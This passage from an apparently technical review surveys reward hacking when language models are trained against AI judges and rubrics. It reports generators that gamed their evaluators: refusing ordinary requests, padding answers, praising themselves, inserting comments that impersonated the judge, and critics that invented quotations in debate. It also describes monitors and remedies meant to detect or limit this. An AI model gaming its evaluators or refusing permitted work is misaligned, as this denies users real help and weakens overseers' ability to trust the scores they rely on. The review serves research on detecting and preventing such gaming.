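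The usual test for over-optimisation compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's. It would not have detected over-optimisation in these generators, because both scores rose together. The test can reveal a flaw in the training judge only if the stronger judge doesn't share it. In this study, the small judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and they may have picked up its weaknesses too. If so, a generator that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the gold judge.

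The study's other experiments fit this explanation. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of generators trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
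| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | Lower still, with more severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict the gold scores of the generators trained with it. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet its generators' gold scores fell. At 4 billion parameters, the distilled judge and the one trained with GRPO alone differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the distilled judge led to high gold scores.

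The researchers conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, and that longer reasoning helps (the short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens). But "effective" here means producing a generator that the gold judge scores highly, and the Llama model that did so was refusing ordinary requests. The same results could mean that exploits transfer better when the training judge imitates the gold judge more closely. Distinguishing these explanations would require grades from people or an unrelated judge.

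OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so GPT-4.1 was only a partly independent check. Arena-Hard also allows Gemini 2.5 as the judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce, so it is unclear whether the refusals would have fooled a judge from another developer. A person reading a few of the refusals would have noticed the problem immediately.

The researchers also added a KL penalty to training with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. Reward hacking followed a similar pattern at all four strengths they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, much as in the 2022 experiments. They tested rubrics only with this judge, and only as guidance for a single overall score, so the study leaves open whether a reasoning judge would resist exploitation better if it had to check specific criteria one by one.

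### Judges that misapply a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) studies judges that mark each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, much as in the sodium bicarbonate example. The paper separates two causes of reward hacking. A judge can misapply a criterion, for instance by accepting a dose of 400 milliequivalents as "about 150", or the rubric can omit something important. For example, if no criterion covers false claims, an answer that recommends the right dose but also invents a dangerous drug interaction could get full marks from a judge that applies the rubric perfectly.

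To measure misapplied criteria, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results with the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

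At each checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

If the judge starts crediting 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%. Counting only newly credited criteria separates the judge's existing mistakes from what the generator has just learned.

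| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel considered about two thirds of the newly earned credit undeserved. For larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

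The panel may be wrong about some of these cases. The researchers compared the models' grades with expert labels for about 3,200 criteria in each field, averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel models scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge about 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of its apparent errors could be the panel's. Errors by the panel would not readily explain why the rate rose during training with the weak judge.

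A separate test on HealthBench shows a similar difference. The generator trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak judge's grades were still of some use, since its generator finished 6.3 points above its starting score.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three types:

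- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them, such as two symptoms when the criterion asks for three.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge gives credit for something that the answer never says, such as the required reason for a recommendation.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic, or a related idea, but does not make the specific claim required.

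The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both judges and changed little during training. In these runs, the generator produced more of the answers that both judges already tended to overrate, and did not discover a new kind of trick.

The strong judge here is the same model that accepted the refusals in the Meta and Yale study. A rubric may have protected it, since a refusal would fail most criteria that ask for specific facts. But the longest of these runs lasted only about 475 steps, while refusals helped the generators in that study most after 700 to 1,000 steps. Longer training might have exposed a similar weakness.

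### Judges with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided relying on a panel by giving the judge a bias that they had chosen themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The feature is either a set of words, a blessing or good wish, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The generator receives only the total, but the researchers record both parts and can see when the bonus starts to rise at the expense of the rubric score.

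They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The generator exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the bias towards blessings when following instructions and the bias towards a fixed layout when answering medical questions. Perhaps the generator rarely produced these features by chance in those runs, which would fit the results of Lyu and colleagues on exposure.

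The researchers define the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. The timing varied widely.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
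| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful answers. If 20% of successful answers contain it, the odds are 0.25, and if 10% of unsuccessful answers do, the odds are about 0.11, so the ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association. In both tasks, exploitation began sooner for features with a higher ratio. This is probably because training reinforces these features along with the successful answers that contain them, so they become common before the generator has learned much about the bonus. Each task had only three runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of them.

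If this pattern holds for natural biases, the hardest to avoid will be preferences for features common in good answers, such as detail or a reassuring tone. In CHERRL, however, the most harmful bias was self-praise, which took longest to appear. The generator trained on instructions with this bias scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3% after training without a bias and 31.7% before training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1%, 47.4% and 42.8%.

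A general benchmark did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5%, slightly higher than the model trained without a bias, which scored 8.5%. The researchers suggest that some exploits match the preferences of the benchmark's judge. The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the Llama model's refusals.

### Noticing exploitation without a stronger judge

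In ordinary training, a developer can't separate a judge's bias from the rest of the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began.

The better of the agent's two versions came within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs with exploitation. In the sixth, the run with the fixed layout, the change was gradual and the agent was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors, which examined a sample of steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases. An answer that ends with a polite phrase looks harmless by itself, and the problem shows only when nearly every answer ends that way. Each run had a single planted bias, so the agent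 might find it harder to separate the several biases of an ordinary judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that requires no other judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the generator has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the generator's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
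2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the generator gives these answers with the rubric in its prompt.
3. They calculate it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. They subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it.

For example, if the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the generator can see the rubric when it writes the answers. It approaches zero as the generator becomes more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

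The gap closely followed the panel's grades in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise during training will be correlated, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's grades, and then stalled or widened. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it did not indicate when to stop.

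The measure works only if the answers written with the rubric remain good. The researchers checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. In the medical run, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1 throughout, compared with at most 0.38 for the generator's ordinary answers. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without it.

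The warning helped only modestly in practice. In the medical runs with the weak judge, panel reward was at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's when training stopped where the gap was closest to zero, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when it stopped at the highest training reward.

The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't mention, because it measures only how well the generator has learned the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric rated the final models below the original ones.

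### Rubrics that omit what matters

To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original medical generator with the version trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

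Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

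During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are easy to add, as with the warning about overcorrection in the sodium bicarbonate rubric.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers met more criteria but contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many "include this" criteria an answer met. The model seems to have earned credit by making more claims, each of which could be false.

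Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Some of the loss therefore came from misapplied criteria, but some remained even when the judge applied them well.

The size of the remaining loss is uncertain. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer, and conciseness was one of the five qualities to rate. These instructions favour the original model's shorter answers. No human raters compared the two versions, and some patients or doctors might prefer a longer, more complete answer.

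HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to faults, at 22.5%. When the panel compared the trained and original models on HealthBench questions, it chose the trained model with the rubric but the original without it on 33% of the questions with a clear winner both times, compared with 70% on the first set. More balanced rubrics may explain part of this difference. But the overall rating without a rubric also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's rubrics can't explain that smaller fall, because the model never trained on them. Training the same generator with more weight on faults would be a more direct test, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

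Developers can also search a rubric for omissions before training starts. In one step of *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer still lacks, and another model turns the valid gaps into new criteria, ignoring any that matter only to that answer's approach. This finds missing content, but a list of things to add could make the imbalance worse unless the developer also looks for padding and false claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric as it is and hides some of its criteria during training, so that no single one has too much influence. This may reduce the gain from exploiting an easy criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

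## Training methods that limit exploitation

Besides using reasoning and rubrics to change how a judge grades, developers can change the training process, for example by limiting the generator's optimisation, retraining the judge or adding an opponent that criticises the generator's answers.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

A KL penalty needs no new labels, only a frozen copy of the generator, but its record is mixed. It brought no measurable gain in OpenAI's 2022 experiments or in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. It changed training only marginally in the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, where models kept searching for loopholes.

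In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that gradient regularization helped a great deal when they trained two small generators on school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct answer provided the reward, a score from 1 to 5. Without any restraint, the generators learned to produce outputs full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

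| Reward and restraint | 0.5B generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |

This result may be consistent with the earlier ones. If a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, as it did in 2022, training can end while the generator is still in a good state, even if longer training would have led it to the same flaw.

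Gradient regularisation works differently. The gradient is the change to the generator's parameters that would raise the reward fastest, and the method maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the restraint. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change in the generator makes a large difference to its reward. True quality rarely changes so abruptly. If an extra bracket turns a score of 1 into a 5, the judge is probably wrong.

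The method adds little computation. In one set-up, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But the method assumes that a judge's errors form sharp peaks. A judge that overrates every confident answer creates a broad, flat region of undeserved reward, and the method could push a generator towards it. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this risk but did not observe it.

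They also tested updating the KL penalty's reference model during training, as *DeepSeekMath* did. On a summarisation task, this helped three of four generators. One with a billion parameters raised its win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a gold reward model. Weakening the penalty did not have the same effect.

Early stopping needs a warning signal other than the training reward. In the unrestrained runs, the gradient norm increased as exploitation began, which could serve as that signal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with a KL penalty.

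The most direct signal of over-optimisation is a small sample of trusted grades. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each model's reward came from a prompted copy of itself. Every 50 to 100 steps, a stronger Claude Opus model, standing in for a human expert, graded some outputs, and training stopped once its grades began to fall. For stories, the best checkpoint achieved 8% of the improvement gained by training directly on the expert's grades. For research plans, it achieved 39%. Early stopping avoids damage, but it can't produce improvements that the model providing the reward doesn't recognise. Ye and Benton also found that over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so it needs to be detected early.

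### Combining several evaluators

If one judge overrates long answers and another overrates confident ones, averaging their scores halves the extra reward an answer gets for either trait. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea to reward models. It also used two more cautious rules, which are described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). One takes the lowest score, and the other lowers the reward when the models disagree.

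Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But generators still exploited errors that every member shared.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors matter. If J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean score has a variance of

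σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Averaging the scores of four judges with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the variance falls only to about two thirds, and adding more judges can't bring it below 56%. When Afrin and Shihab tested real judges, four reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to roughly that correlation. But they measured errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share, so the true benefit of using several judges may be larger.

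Taking the lowest score has a similar limit, because it fails when all the judges make the same error. Suppose three judges give an honest answer 7, 7 and 6. If two of them overrate a padded answer, giving it 9, 9 and 3, the honest answer wins on the lowest score but loses on the average. If the third judge also overrates padding and gives it an 8, the padded answer wins on both. Under the lowest-score rule, one judge can also make a good answer lose by mistakenly scoring it low.

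Disagreement between judges can't reveal a shared error either. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give an answer that is two points better.

In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Ranking answers by the lowest score any judge gave them succeeded for 13, and using the best single judge, chosen on separate data, succeeded for 9. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Averaging clearly reduced how much the chosen answers' scores overstated their quality. The generator was very weak, solving about 3% of problems, and did not train on the scores, so the test provides little evidence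 about exploits that develop during training.

Each extra judge also increases the computation needed for grading. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation, either because the members share most of one network or because developers average several reward models' parameters into one model. However, sharing a network probably makes the members' errors more alike.

### Retraining the evaluator alongside the generator

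A generator can exploit a fixed evaluator's flaws throughout training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual alternative, in which people compare the generator's latest answers after each round of training and the reward model learns from these comparisons before the next round. The main drawback is that each round needs new human labels.

Ye and Benton measured how many labels this takes, again with Claude Opus as the expert. For the story writer, rewriting the judge's rubric to reflect the expert's feedback achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement with about 3,000 expert grades. Nearly all of that gain came from the first rewrite. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written gradings worked better. It achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more per round, and all of it with 20,000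 at the start and 10,000 more per round.

A judge trained only on the expert's scores, without the written feedback, did much worse. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the generator over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Fresh labels therefore don't prevent over-optimisation if the evaluator learns too little from each one.

The percentages measure how highly Claude Opus graded the outputs. In the Meta and Yale study, judges also learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, and the generators fooled the stronger model too. Only human grades could rule out that the outputs here fooled Claude Opus in the same way.

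*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model without new labels by reweighting the old comparisons. Answers that the current generator is likely to write count for more. This method beat standard RLHF on summarisation and chat, but reweighting can't correct for a trick that appears nowhere in the old data.

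Where a rule can check some answers, the labels are nearly free. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model at every step of a generator's training. The reward model sees the reference answer to each mathematics problem. Each update uses a pair of solutions:

1. A rule-based checker picks one of the generator's new solutions that it marks as correct. The checker misses many correct solutions, finding only 63% of them in one test, but 96% of those it accepted were correct.
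2. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer no longer matches.
3. Training widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
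| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen generator's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers stayed at about 89.7% during Cooper's training, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected most of the benefit of the updates. Cooper beats the checker alone by only half a point, so its practical value depends on tasks where rules can label some answers but not most.

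*RL Tango* (2025) trained a generator and a verifier with reinforcement learning, alternating three training steps for the generator with one for the verifier. The 7-billion-parameter verifier judged each step of a solution and then the whole, and its reward depended mainly on whether its final verdict matched the known answer. The generator earned reward for correct answers and for solution steps that the verifier approved. The weight on the verifier's approval shrank during training, partly to guard against reward hacking. The generator averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

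Early in training, most solutions were incorrect, and the verifier soon learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counted more. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each incorrect one.

The opposite collapse, in which evaluators accept everything, can happen once a generator becomes good. *PROVE* (2026) studied agents that check one another's work. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting without looking for evidence earns an average of 10p points and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting everything earns more than rejecting everything whenever more than half the work is correct. Penalising agents for accepting bad work raises this threshold but does not remove it. With an extra penalty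 of 10 points, accepting everything would still earn more once more than two thirds of the work was correct. The right penalty also changes as the agents improve.

Without gold labels, an evaluator and a generator trained together can settle on a shared error, and their growing agreement then looks like progress. Wang and colleagues raise this danger in their survey of reward hacking. DeepSeekMath-V2, which alternated between improving its verifier and its generator, faced this risk when the verifier began to label its own training data.

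A small number of gold labels may be enough to limit exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the generator's solutions. After long training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. However, these problems had definite answers, and medical or creative tasks may not have equally reliable answers for even 1% of problems.

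### Training on hard negative examples

The altered solutions in Cooper are hard negatives, bad answers that closely resemble good ones. None was designed to copy the exploit that defeated the fixed reward model, so the protection may extend to flaws that the negatives don't contain. But the constant updates could also have helped just because a changing reward model is harder to exploit. A better test, which Hong and colleagues did not run, would leave one kind of flaw out of the negatives and check whether a generator learns to exploit it.

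The success of the retrained judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, however, covers only known empty answers. Extra training can also create new flaws. The fine-tuned judge that Lyu and colleagues tested had become easier to fool with a single symbol.

Developers can also train a model to produce the negative examples. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewarded a generator for writing false answers that a hallucination detector failed to catch. The generator learned to earn the reward more easily by writing true answers, which the detector rightly did not flag. The researchers added checks that each answer was false, but the generator then turned to trivial answers and refusals, which required a further penalty. The checks are themselves evaluators, so the quality of the negative examples depends on how well the checks resist exploitation.

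### Adding an opponent

OpenAI's 2024 prover–verifier games trained a generator to produce hard negatives for a small verifier. On school mathematics problems, a "helpful" generator earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, while a "sneaky" generator earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, using the known answers as labels. Over several rounds, it became harder to fool, and people found the helpful generator's solutions easier to check.

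Debate training needs no gold labels and leaves the judge unchanged. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, both as a generator that writes a solution and as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

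Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the generator did not learn to impersonate it.

The generator's peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. When the correct answers aren't available, a developer can't tell which checkpoint is best, so they need a training method that maintains accuracy even if it runs too long.

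Debate takes longer to reach its peak, because only half of each batch trains the generator's solutions and stable training required a learning rate four times lower. The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit worked, but it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default.

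A prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the critic received more reward for winning and so learned to nitpick. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge, though the generator also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

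Training the critic together with the generator appears essential, since a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. These results all concern problems with a definite answer. On questions of taste or values, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

### Keeping the training evaluator out of the final test

The final remedy changes how developers measure the result: they assess the generator with an evaluator that did not supply its reward.

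The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) followed this rule. It used a 4-billion-parameter guard model, Qwen3Guard, to reward the chat model Qwen3-4B for safe responses to harmful requests. One version of the reward depended only on safety. The other used a separate model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, which had not supplied the reward, then assessed safety. These are the results without extended reasoning.

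| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The main problem with the safety-only reward was that the model trained on it refused nearly everything. Both outside evaluators still gave the model almost perfect safety scores, because they also count refusals as safe. Measuring the refusal rate, which the reward left out, revealed the problem.

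Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of responses from the model trained with the combined reward as not safe, while WildGuard classified only 1.9% that way. Part of the difference comes from Qwen3-235B's stricter standards, since it also gave the original model a lower score than WildGuard did. Human labels would be needed to tell which figure is more accurate.

Qwen3-235B is also less independent of the guard model than it looks, because the Qwen Team used several Qwen models, including an earlier version of Qwen3-235B, to label the guard model's training data. If those models wrongly treat some kind of harmful advice as safe, the guard model may have learned the same mistake. The chat model can then earn reward for giving that advice, and the later Qwen3-235B may approve it. WildGuard comes from outside the Qwen family, so it is less likely to share the mistake, but models from different developers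 can also make similar errors.

Results from an unrelated evaluator are also uncertain. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended tasks, whether a remedy appears to work can therefore depend on which judge a developer chooses.

The table sets the remedies side by side. The effects come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the remedies.

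| Remedy | Measured effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Accuracy of 55.5% instead of 1.9% in one mathematics test, but no measurable gain in other studies | May only delay exploitation |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% in the same mathematics test | Could favour errors that affect a broad range of answers |
| Early stopping on trusted grades | 8% and 39% of the possible improvement on two writing tasks | Can't add what the judge fails to recognise |
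| Several evaluators | Less inflated scores and slightly better choices | Errors that all the members share |
| Retraining the evaluator | Accuracy of 58.0% instead of 38.9% with Cooper | Needs fresh gold labels, or the pair may settle on a shared error |
| Hard negatives | Near-complete rejection of known empty answers | Little evidence on unseen flaws |
| Debate | 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and a more stable judge | The critic can exploit the judge |
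| Separate test evaluator | Can expose exploits specific to the training evaluator | Misses shared errors and anything that neither evaluator measures |

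## Measuring an evaluator's agreement with human judgement

When two held-out judges disagree about whether a remedy worked, human grades can show which judge is closer to the truth. The usual test keeps both the evaluator and the outputs fixed. A developer has people grade a set of outputs, runs the finished evaluator on the same outputs and compares the two sets of grades. The most obvious statistic, the share of outputs on which the grades agree, can be high even when the evaluator is useless.

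### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people grade 100 responses and find 10 of them unsafe. An evaluator that passes every response agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two raters, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of such statistics, gives the formula as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

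Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose at random which responses to pass. Here people pass 90% of the responses and the evaluator passes 100%, so by chance they would agree on "safe" in 90% of cases (0.9 × 1.0) and on "unsafe" in none. Their observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.

Another evaluator might catch 8 of the 10 unsafe responses and wrongly flag 8 of the 90 safe ones. It also agrees with people 90% of the time. But it passes only 84 responses, so chance agreement is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or 77.2%, and kappa is 0.56.

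Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, as with kappa. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the raters' grades pooled, so the evaluator that passes everything scores about −0.05. Unlike kappa, alpha also works with more than two raters, with numerical scores and with missing grades. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the grades at random in three simulated datasets. Alpha barely changed, while a related statistic that discards any item with a missing grade was off by more than 20%. This matters because annotators rarely all grade every item in a large dataset.

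Kappa and alpha both depend on how common unsafe responses are. The evaluator with a kappa of 0.56 catches 80% of unsafe responses and passes 91% of safe ones. With those rates unchanged, its kappa would be 0.71 if half the responses were unsafe and 0.14 if only 1% were. Zapf and colleagues therefore warn against fixed cut-offs, such as calling any value above 0.6 "substantial".

### Sensitivity and specificity

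Measuring accuracy on good and bad outputs separately avoids this problem. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. The evaluator that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, while the other evaluator has 91% and 80%. Safety studies often swap the two names, because they treat a violation as the positive case.

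*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the two rates. It compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The kappa values below are calculated from the counts it reports.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable responses passed | 85% | 92% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 85% | 90% |
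| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Ordinary accuracy and kappa favour judge B, mostly because acceptable responses are so common. Balanced accuracy favours judge A, which is the better choice for comparing generators. If one generator's true violation rate is 10 points higher than another's, a judge will on average measure a difference of

10 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) points.

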